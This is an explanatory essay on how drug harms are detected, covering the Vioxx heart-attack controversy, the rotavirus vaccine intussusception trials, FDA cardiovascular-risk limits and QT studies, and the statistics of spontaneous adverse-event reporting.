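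Naproxen would have had to be remarkably effective at preventing heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third of heart attacks in people at high risk, and no large placebo-controlled trial had shown that naproxen prevented any. Chance might explain part of the gap, since there were only 24 heart attacks in all. In 2000 the naproxen explanation was therefore reasonable but untested. Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom (2004) write in *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* that regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted it, and that they should have investigated further. If the explanation was wrong and rofecoxib was causing heart attacks, patients would keep having avoidable ones during any delay.

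### What the published paper left out

The three missing heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, became the most bitterly disputed part of the case. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal that published VIGOR, wrote that at least two of the paper's authors knew of these heart attacks by July 2000, more than four months before publication. Their evidence was a company memo that lawyers obtained by subpoena. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

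According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck replied that the three heart attacks occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. Bombardier gave HealthDay the same defence in *Vioxx Drama Echoes Earlier Concerns About Missing Data*. The cut-off for heart events was 10 February 2000, about five weeks before the trial ended. Egilman and Presler object that this date differed from the cut-off for stomach events and had no scientific justification. Mayer points out that Merck presented the later data publicly at an FDA meeting in February 2001. The editors of the journal that published the trial acknowledge learning of the three heart attacks that year, but say they had assumed the authors found out too late to include them.

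Adding the three heart attacks raises the relative risk, the rate on rofecoxib divided by the rate on naproxen, from 4.25 to 5.0. Merck argued that this did not materially change the paper's conclusions, which is fair for the main comparison. The omission mattered more for patients who had no medical need for aspirin. The paper reported no significant difference among these patients, which could suggest that the danger was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin. All three missing heart attacks were in this group, and they raise its count on rofecoxib from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on naproxen. The new relative risk is 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 12.8, which is still not statistically significant but is no evidence that these patients were safe.

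Trials other than VIGOR also had reporting problems. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of industry-sponsored writing, describes ADVANTAGE, a shorter Merck trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen in more than 5,500 patients. The critique says that the published paper omitted some deaths, and quotes the paper's first author as saying that Merck ran the trial and wrote the first draft. Merck also tested rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease. In July 2001 it reported to the FDA 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, in groups of just over 1,000 each. It counted only deaths that occurred during treatment or soon after. Researchers who later studied documents from the litigation found that a fuller count put the death rate on rofecoxib at about three times the placebo rate.

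Merck has consistently denied wrongdoing. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a statement for the company, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that it acted improperly "simply false". By early 2007 Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases that juries had decided, according to Mayer. Later that year it settled most of the American claims for $4.85 billion without admitting fault. None of this resolves the scientific dispute, because a jury has to decide whether the drug caused one particular person's heart attack and whether the company gave adequate warning.

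### From the first signal to withdrawal

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000. An advisory committee discussed them in February 2001. In April 2002, 22 months after receiving the data, the FDA changed the label to mention the possible cardiovascular risk. Merck continued to promote rofecoxib heavily in the meantime. According to the plaintiffs' law firm Beasley Allen, Merck issued a press release in May 2001 titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx", which the FDA later criticised in a warning letter.

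Some researchers used medical records to study how rofecoxib users fared outside trials. Karha and Topol list studies with very different results. One in Tennessee found that new users of more than 25 mg a day had almost twice the risk of serious heart disease as people who took no such painkillers, while one in Canada found no increase in heart attacks. Merck answered that only randomised trials could settle the matter. It had a point, because people whose doctors choose a particular painkiller may differ from other patients in ways the records do not show. But as Topol complained in *Failing the Public Health* (2004), Merck did not start a suitable trial and the FDA did not ask for one. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA had little power to order such a trial once a drug was on sale.

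Better use of medical records might have revealed the harm earlier. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from British general practices. The researchers first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, a difference that would have become statistically significant three years after launch. When the researchers instead compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, the increase in risk was 83%, and two years of data would have been enough to detect it. The second method cancels out lasting differences between people, but it can exaggerate the risk of a new drug. As a drug becomes more popular, people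 are more likely to be taking it later than earlier, whether or not it harms them.

Evidence from randomised trials was accumulating too. In November 2004, five weeks after the withdrawal, Swiss and British researchers published a pooled analysis of 18 trials in people with arthritis or back pain. They added the trials in the order their data had become available and recalculated the relative risk of heart attack each time. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

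This is strong evidence that the heart attacks in VIGOR were not due to chance, but it is weaker evidence against the naproxen explanation. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks, and the trials before it had shown no increase. In the comparisons with placebo alone, the relative risk was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which includes both no effect and a tripling of the risk. To rule out the naproxen explanation, the researchers turned to 11 observational studies, which together suggested that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14%, and by 25% at most. Protection of that size could not account for all of the difference in VIGOR, even if the true relative risk was only 1.7, the bottom of the trial's confidence interval. But most of those 11 studies appeared in 2002 or later, so the case against the naproxen explanation was weaker in 2000 than it looks in hindsight.

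Merck's own pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials had found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But the patients had been in a trial for only about six months on average. Merck also counted heart attacks together with strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In the arthritis trials, strokes were about equally common with and without rofecoxib, so including them made a rise in heart attacks harder to see.

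APPROVe, the trial that ended the argument, was meant to show that rofecoxib could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 2,586 people who had already had polyps to 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. Independent committees reviewed suspected clotting events without knowing who was taking which, and confirmed events in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo.

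The trial's safety board recommended stopping it two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004. Langton and colleagues note that three weeks before the withdrawal, the company had written to Australian doctors to reassure them about the drug's effects on the heart.

Merck said that the risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment, but this looks doubtful. A real delay would help explain why shorter trials had missed the danger, and would mean that people who took rofecoxib briefly had little to fear. In the first 18 months of APPROVe, 22 people on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had confirmed events. Afterwards the numbers were 24 and 6. But the investigators chose this dividing point after seeing the data, and the figures for the first 18 months are compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in risk to slightly more than a doubling. Karha and Topol point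 out that the two groups in VIGOR had begun to diverge within 30 days. Another placebo-controlled trial, *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Rofecoxib in Colorectal Cancer* (2007), found more cardiovascular events on rofecoxib even though half the patients had taken their treatment for no more than 7.4 months.

Not everyone thought Merck should have withdrawn the drug. In a reply to Krumholz and colleagues, the rheumatologist Maarten Boers, who had served on advisory boards for two other drug companies, argued that APPROVe was a poor guide for arthritis patients, most of whom would take another painkiller if they could not have rofecoxib. For most of them, he wrote, an ulcer or a bleed was a much greater danger than a heart attack. His argument is about whether the benefits were worth the risk, so someone who accepts every number from APPROVe could still agree with him.

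### How many people did it harm?

The best-known estimate comes from Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), who used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large California health insurer and hospital group. Among people who had taken painkillers of this type, they compared those who had a heart attack or died suddenly from heart disease with similar people who did not. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*, a trade report on their paper, gives a 34% higher risk for rofecoxib users. Naproxen users had a 14% higher risk, although the naproxen explanation predicts a lower one. Graham, who worked for the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

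The number of these cases is an estimate rather than a count, based on the number of prescriptions, a background rate of heart disease, and relative risks from the randomised trials, which were higher than the 1.34 in Graham's own data. The number of additional cases is proportional to the relative risk minus one, so a relative risk of 1.34 instead of 2 would give about a third as many. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reported that the 1.34 was a corrected figure, because the researchers had at first applied their criteria for choosing patients incorrectly.

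The number of deaths is even less certain. HealthDay, in *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005), reported that up to 40% of the additional cases may have been fatal, which would mean roughly 35,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an essay in favour of publishing trial data, gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. The trials do not show which estimate is right. In APPROVe, ten people died in each group, and two people on rofecoxib and three on placebo died of heart attacks. The higher estimates assume that heart attacks caused by rofecoxib are fatal as often as other heart attacks.

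Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That figure comes from applying APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 people to all 80 million users, as if each had taken the drug for up to three years. Many took it for only a few weeks, so the true number is probably much lower. For the United States, tens of thousands of additional heart attacks is a reasonable estimate from the evidence, but not a measured total.

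### Would a larger trial have prevented it?

At least four things went wrong, and people on both sides still argue about each of them.

| Failure | What the record shows | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Trials not designed to find the harm | Merck knew of a possible clotting risk, but its early trials were mostly short and enrolled low-risk patients | Whether the early evidence called for a heart trial before approval |
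| A signal explained away | The VIGOR paper credited naproxen with the difference, and regulators accepted this | Whether Merck believed the explanation or used it to protect sales |
| Incomplete reporting | The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks that at least two authors knew about | Whether the cut-off date justified this |
| Slow action | The label changed 22 months after the FDA received the data, and nobody ran a trial designed to measure heart attacks | Whether the evidence before APPROVe justified withdrawal |

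Testing more patients could have helped with only the first of these problems. VIGOR was large enough to find a statistically significant difference in heart attacks, so from 2000 onwards the problem was how people interpreted and handled the result. Doubling the number of patients would have narrowed the confidence interval around the relative risk of 5, but without a placebo group, Merck could still have attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. A larger trial also would not have added the missing heart attacks to the paper or made the FDA change the label sooner.

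APPROVe had less than a third as many patients as VIGOR, but it gave a clearer answer because it lasted three years and compared rofecoxib with a placebo, at a dose that doctors prescribed for long-term use. It also followed its patients for more time in total, about 6,400 patient-years compared with 5,400 in VIGOR. Merck began enrolling patients in APPROVe in February 2000, before it had VIGOR's results. A trial of the same design, started in 1999 in people at higher risk of heart disease, could probably have settled the question a year or two sooner.

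## When is a trial that finds no harm strong evidence?

APPROVe settled the question about rofecoxib, but Merck had designed the trial to study bowel polyps. In the same decade, regulators were learning to ask for trials designed to look for a specific harm. When a particular harm worries them, they now ask the company to name it in advance and define what counts as a case. The company must then test enough people to rule out a stated level of that harm, and give reason to believe that the study could have detected it.

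### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year. It killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and about 600,000 worldwide. In August 1998 the United States licensed the first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield.

The trials before licensing had included a few cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. It can be fatal without treatment. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls.

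The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but this is weak evidence of harm. More than two-thirds of the infants had received the vaccine, so even if it were harmless, there would be about a 39% chance of at least five of the six cases falling in that group. Oregon Health Division's *CDC Recommends Postponement of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) gives a p-value of 0.67, which is far from statistically significant. The result is even weaker evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk, calculated from the same six cases, runs from about 0.26 to 109, which is consistent with the vaccine preventing about three-quarters of cases or multiplying them about a hundredfold.

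The researchers published these results in 1998 under a title that began "Lack of an apparent association". Officials were more cautious, because three of the five vaccinated infants with intussusception had fallen ill within about a week of a dose. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after licensing.

By early June 1999, the national system for reporting suspected vaccine harms had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four for other vaccines in the previous eight years. The RotaShield total soon reached 15, and 12 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have fallen ill in that window by chance after the 1.5 million doses given, so the count alone was not alarming. But doctors report only some of the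 cases they see, and early data from California and Minnesota also pointed to a raised risk. On 16 July the CDC recommended suspending the vaccine.

Larger studies confirmed the danger. According to a later CDC review, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, infants in the three to seven days after their first dose were 37 times as likely to have intussusception as unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110). The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999.

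At a risk of 1 in 10,000, we would expect one extra case among the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the trials. Trials of that size would usually find "no significant difference" whether the vaccine was harmless or had RotaShield's risk, so the finding was almost no evidence that the vaccine was harmless.

### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not share RotaShield's problem. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe the trial in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. Most of them had worked on it at Merck. Investigators in 11 countries randomly assigned about 70,000 infants to RotaTeq or a placebo. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed this follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine checked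 every suspected case against fixed criteria.

The investigators counted cases of intussusception in the first week after a dose as well as over 42 days, because extra cases are easier to detect if they cluster soon after a dose. Without any vaccine, about 50 infants in 100,000 have intussusception in a year, so ten extra cases would raise the yearly total by only a fifth. But fewer than one in 100,000 would have it in any given five days, so ten extra cases in the same five days after a dose would multiply the rate more than tenfold. The investigators also gave the first dose at 6 to 12 weeks of age, when intussusception is still uncommon.

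A separate safety board learned each confirmed case's group as soon as the case came in. If cases in the vaccine group significantly outnumbered those in the placebo group over either period, the board could recommend stopping the trial. To succeed, the trial also had to end with an upper 95% confidence limit of no more than 10 for the relative risk over 42 days. With eight cases in all, for instance, no more than four could be in the vaccine group. Merck planned for 60,000 infants, with the option of adding 10,000 at a time up to 100,000. The result after 60,000 did not meet the criterion, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

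Vesikari, Matson and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*. Within 42 days of a dose, 6 of 34,035 vaccinated infants and 5 of 34,003 infants given a placebo had intussusception. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's repeated checks, was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. Without the adjustment, it was 1.2. Over a year, there were 12 cases in the vaccine group and 15 in the placebo group.

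The confidence interval rules out only risks more than 6.4 times that of the placebo group. About 15 in 100,000 infants given the placebo had intussusception, so 6.4 times that risk would mean roughly 80 extra cases per 100,000, eight times RotaShield's risk. By itself, the interval does not show that RotaTeq was safer than RotaShield.

The better evidence is that RotaTeq's trial ran to the end. Heyse and colleagues simulated the trial thousands of times. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk, concentrated soon after the first dose, crossed a stopping boundary in 85% or 91% of runs, depending on which study of RotaShield supplied the pattern. A harmless vaccine crossed one in 6% of runs. The trial was therefore about six to ten times as likely to run to the end if RotaTeq was harmless as if it had RotaShield's pattern of risk.

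Surveillance later found that the newer vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, did carry a small risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, a study of an Indian vaccine, cites estimates of one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two vaccines in the United States, Australia, England, Mexico and Brazil. At those rates, the 34,035 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had between zero and two extra cases.

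Even pooled trials can be too small to detect a rare harm. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with about 200,000 participants and counted 11 cases of intussusception in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days. Suppose a vaccine causes 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants, all in the week after the first dose. By the formula for trials with a background rate, a trial that counted only cases in that week would still need about 1.2 million infants per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

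So the trial's result was correct for the question it was designed to answer, and the later discovery did not contradict it. Health authorities kept the newer vaccines in use. In the trial, RotaTeq had cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the targeted rotavirus types by 94.5%, a benefit that far outweighed so small a risk for most infants.

### How much extra risk can a trial exclude?

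In 2008 the FDA set a limit on heart risk for a whole class of drugs, those that treat diabetes. These drugs lower blood sugar, but the dispute over rosiglitazone had shown that no one could be sure how they affected the heart. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), formally a recommendation, asked companies to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on a new drug with those in a control group. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8 before a company applied for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3 before approval, another heart trial was generally unnecessary.

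The calculation is simple when two equal groups have rare events. If a people on the drug and b people in the control group have an event, the relative risk is a/b and the upper limit is approximately

(a/b) × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 50 events in each group, the square root is 0.2 and the upper limit is exp(0.392), or 1.48. A trial that finds no difference with these counts therefore excludes a rise of more than 48%. The table compares this result with three other invented ones.

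| Events on drug / control | Relative risk (95% interval) | Rise excluded | Consequence under the 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 10 | 1.0 (0.42 to 2.40) | Above 140% | More data needed before applying |
| 50 / 50 | 1.0 (0.68 to 1.48) | Above 48% | Approval possible, further trial required |
| 250 / 250 | 1.0 (0.84 to 1.19) | Above 19% | Approval possible, usually no further heart trial |
| 300 / 200 | 1.5 (1.25 to 1.79) | Above 79% | Below 1.8, but evidence of harm |

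Each of the first three trials found the same number of events in both groups, but they justify very different conclusions. In the last row, the drug meets the 1.8 limit even though the trial shows that it probably does harm. The FDA warned about such cases, saying that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8.

Rofecoxib's early placebo comparisons would have failed this test, because their upper limit for heart attacks was 3.12.

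Because the limit depends on the number of events, a company can't meet it just by enrolling many healthy people for a few months. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 91 events for an 80% chance of excluding a relative risk of 1.8, and about 456 to exclude 1.3. At two events per 100 patients a year, those trials would need about 4,550 and 22,800 patient-years of follow-up. The FDA therefore asked companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more events and are also likely to take the drug once it is on sale. It also expected trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, and gave a minimum of two years as an example.

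Even the stricter limit does not rule out considerable harm. If 2% of patients have an event each year without the drug, a relative risk just under 1.3 would mean almost 6,000 extra events a year among a million users. Choosing 1.3 rather than 1.1 or 1.5 is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate and how large a trial to demand.

The FDA withdrew the rule, which was meant to catch dangerous drugs, in March 2020. *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, reports that none of the heart trials run under the rule had found an increase in events caused by blocked arteries, and that some had found a reduction. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that such results led the FDA to approve empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with diabetes.

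The FDA's advisers still wanted good heart data before approval, but thought the need for later trials should depend on warning signs from a drug's own development. That was reasonable after a decade of reassuring results, though nobody could have known those results without running the trials. The 2020 draft dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits. It recommends treating at least 1,500 patients for a year, fifteen times the number in the general guideline E1, and 500 for two years. At least 1,200 patients should be over 65 or have heart or kidney disease.

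### Could the study have detected the harm?

Checking the upper confidence limit guards against being falsely reassured by a trial that is too small, but not by one that is insensitive. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of heart attacks, but half the patients assigned to it stop taking their tablets early. The difference between the groups shrinks, and the whole confidence interval for the ratio of their heart attack rates moves towards 1. False diagnoses of heart attack in both groups shrink the difference further and make the interval misleadingly narrow.

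FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), another guideline agreed through the ICH, discusses this problem in terms of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The guideline is mainly about whether drugs work, but it applies the same reasoning to safety. A trial that finds a difference was sensitive enough to detect it, but when a trial finds none, either there was no difference or the trial could not have detected it.

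According to the guideline, a company also has less reason to be careful when it hopes to find no difference. Patients who skip doses and doctors who misclassify events make it harder to show that a drug works, so a company trying to prove a benefit tries hard to prevent both. In a trial meant to show no difference, the same errors help the company. The incentive to be careless has limits, because imprecise measurements widen the confidence interval and make it harder to exclude the stated level of risk.

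Researchers can check a trial's sensitivity by including a positive control, a treatment known to have the effect. Drug companies routinely do this in studies of heart rhythm. The QT interval, measured on an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to discharge and recharge electrically with each beat, usually around 400 milliseconds. Some drugs lengthen it, which can trigger a rhythm called torsade de pointes and lead to sudden death. *Clinical evaluation of QT/QTc prolongation and proarrhythmic potential for nonantiarrhythmic drugs* (2006) ranks such rhythm disturbances as the second most common reason for withdrawing a drug.

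Torsade, the rhythm disturbance, is far too rare to count in an ordinary trial, so investigators measure the QT interval instead, usually in healthy volunteers. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, sets the level of concern at about 5 milliseconds, because drugs that lengthen the interval by no more than that do not appear to cause torsade. Investigators compare the drug with a placebo at several times after a dose and take the largest average difference. The study is negative if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds.

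A careless study could easily miss an effect of 5 milliseconds, because that is little more than 1% of the interval, which also varies with posture, activity, meals and the time of day. E14 therefore recommends giving some volunteers, or the same volunteers on another occasion, a drug known to lengthen the interval. A common choice is the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which typically adds 10 milliseconds or slightly more.

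In a hypothetical study, the new drug adds 1 millisecond, with an upper limit of 4. If moxifloxacin adds 11 milliseconds in the same study, with a lower limit of 8, the investigators can conclude that they would have noticed a worrying effect of the new drug. If moxifloxacin adds only 2 milliseconds, with a lower limit of −1, the study has failed to detect a known effect. Its clean result for the new drug then doesn't count as evidence of no harm, even though the new drug's numbers are the same.

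The control must also show that the study can detect small effects. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022) warns that a study may detect a control's very large effect and still miss one of 5 milliseconds. Investigators can therefore check whether they also detect the control's effect at times when it is weaker. The size and timing of the effect should also resemble what earlier studies found.

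A company may leave out the positive control if it has tested its drug at well above the highest concentration expected in patients, commonly twice as high. The higher concentration should make any effect larger and easier to see. If testing at that concentration would be unsafe, reassuring laboratory and animal studies can make up for the smaller margin. Without a positive control or such studies, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect. If the upper limit is below 10 milliseconds, it will conclude only that a true effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely.

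Positive controls are practical in QT studies because a single dose of moxifloxacin changes the interval only briefly and rarely harms a healthy volunteer. Researchers testing AI models can likewise plant a flaw in a model. But Merck could not have given RotaShield to thousands of infants to find out whether its staff would notice the bowel obstructions (intussusception). The placebo group in its RotaTeq trial provided another check. At the background rate Merck had assumed, about 4.8 infants in that group should have had intussusception within 42 days of a dose, and the investigators found five. With so few cases this check is rough, but it suggests that they were not missing many.

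### Harms that nobody has named

All these methods depend on someone having thought of the harm. Merck looked for intussusception because infants who received RotaShield had suffered it. The FDA asked for heart trials of diabetes drugs after the alarm over rosiglitazone, and regulators wrote E14 after several drugs had caused fatal rhythm disturbances. In each case, people suspected the harm because of products already on sale. A positive control for the QT interval doesn't show whether the trial would detect liver damage.

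Large trials offer some protection against harms that nobody suspected. If none of the 34,035 infants given RotaTeq had a particular serious illness during follow-up, the rule of three puts its rate below about 1 in 11,000, provided staff would have recognised and recorded it. In 2013 a diabetes trial of saxagliptin in more than 16,000 patients found no increase in its main combined outcome of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, but 27% more patients on the drug were admitted to hospital with heart failure. The investigators could detect this because they had also recorded those admissions.

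Even after the RotaTeq trial, regulators asked for further studies once the vaccine was licensed, because infants vaccinated in ordinary clinics might differ from those in the trial. One of these studies, run by Merck, was to follow about 44,000 infants, and another, sponsored by the FDA and the CDC, was to follow about 90,000.

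## How are drugs watched after approval, and what does that find?

The later studies of RotaTeq looked for a harm that doctors already suspected. Unsuspected harms are more often found when a doctor or patient notices a problem after the drug goes on sale and reports it. Pharmacovigilance, the collection and study of evidence about a drug's harms, mainly after approval, starts with these reports.

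### From a patient to a database

If a woman develops jaundice five weeks after starting a new drug, her doctor may not be able to tell whether the drug caused it. The doctor can still send in a spontaneous report, which is a report of a suspected drug harm that is not collected through a study. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, asks patients to report too, even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the side effect (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026).

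Regulators accept a report if it identifies a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and an event. A useful report also gives the dose, the dates, the patient's other medicines and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. American doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a company that learns of a serious event not listed on the drug's label has to tell the FDA within 15 days.

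Staff then code the report in standard terms, so that a computer can count one doctor's "yellow eyes" and another's "jaundice" together. The FDA uses an international dictionary called MedDRA for this. As in trials, the coders' choices affect the counts. Staff also have to find duplicates, because the patient, the doctor and the company may all report the same case.

The coded report goes into a national or regional database. Britain has collected reports since 1964 through the Yellow Card scheme, which it set up after thalidomide. The EU's database is EudraVigilance.

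In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS, which had held its drug reports since 2012. The FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from vaccines to animal feed and cost roughly $37 million a year. It planned to have all of these products in AEMS by the end of May, with reports published in real time. The agency had already moved from quarterly to daily publication of drug reports in August 2025, so real-time publication was a smaller change for drugs.

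The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that the launch did not change the rules on submitting reports. Faster publication also does not make a report more reliable. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, points out in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that the FDA had not explained how it would check the credibility of reports that appear in real time.

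### Searching for signals

A signal is evidence that a drug may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove the link. As in a trial, a few well-documented cases can be enough for a signal if the event is rare and usually caused by drugs. For other events, regulators use statistics to decide which of the many combinations of drug and event to examine first.

One widely used statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on Yellow Card data. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention an event with the share among reports on all other drugs. In this invented example, the event is liver failure:

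| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports on drug P and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, so

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 4

The 95% confidence interval comes from the same four totals:

4 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/500 − 1/1,000 − 1/100,000))

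This gives a range from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and a value of 4 is roughly the cutoff for the usual 5% test. Drug P easily qualifies, with a chi-squared of about 43. EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for EudraVigilance, kept these thresholds almost unchanged. It also allowed a simpler rule of at least three cases and a confidence interval whose lower end is 1 or more. The agency acknowledged that there is no correct threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real harms but also produces more false alarms.

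Most alerts do not reveal new side effects. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to the 15 newly marketed British drugs with the most reports, they got 481 alerts. Of these, 70% were known side effects and 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease. The other 17%, about 80 alerts, needed further evaluation, which is a manageable number for a reviewer who would otherwise face every combination of drug and reaction in the database.

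### Why the ratio is not a rate

The 1,000 in the table is the number of reports, and the database does not show how many people took drug P. The 20 cases would be 1 in 500 users if 10,000 people took it and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did, but the ratio would be 4 in both cases. A ratio of 4 therefore does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure, or that 2% of its users suffer it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a methods paper, warns that such ratios cannot estimate risk and do not establish cause.

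The ratio also changes when people report other side effects or other drugs more often. Suppose a news story about nausea prompts 1,000 extra reports of nausea on drug P. Liver failure now makes up 1% of the drug's reports instead of 2%, so the ratio drops to 2, although the number of liver failure reports hasn't changed. If another drug instead attracts 1,500 extra reports of liver failure, the comparison share rises to almost 2% and drug P's ratio falls to about 1. Statisticians call this masking, and it is one reason the EMA guideline cautions that a drug without a statistical alert may still cause the harm.

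Doctors and patients report only a small share of adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. If the 20 reports on drug P represent 6% of the cases, there were really about 330. There would be about 110 cases if 82% went unreported, and 1,000 if 98% did. Because the unreported share varies this much, we cannot correct for it by multiplying every count by the same number.

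Serious reactions are not reliably reported either. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases. But at one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Yellow Card reports with British hospital admissions for 20 kinds of drug reaction. Reports ranged from 0% to 130% of admissions, depending on the reaction, and a figure above 100% shows that the two sets of records do not cover the same cases.

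Publicity can increase reports of a harm even when the harm hasn't become more common. Dabigatran, a blood thinner, went on sale in the United States in late 2010 as an alternative to warfarin. In 2011 the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin. Doctors know that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom report it, whereas a bleed on a new drug attracts attention. Researchers needed to know how many people were taking each drug before they could compare the actual bleeding rates.

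### Deciding whether the drug is to blame

After an alert, a reviewer reads the individual reports. For the woman with jaundice, the reviewer would ask whether five weeks is a plausible delay, whether she had viral hepatitis or drank heavily, and what else she was taking. Recovery after stopping the drug suggests that the drug was the cause, though many illnesses get better anyway. If the jaundice came back when she took the drug again, that would be much stronger evidence, but doctors rarely risk this on purpose. The cause may also be a drug she no longer takes. Hammad and colleagues give the example of long-term treatment with a cell-killing drug whose harm appears only after the patient has switched to something else.

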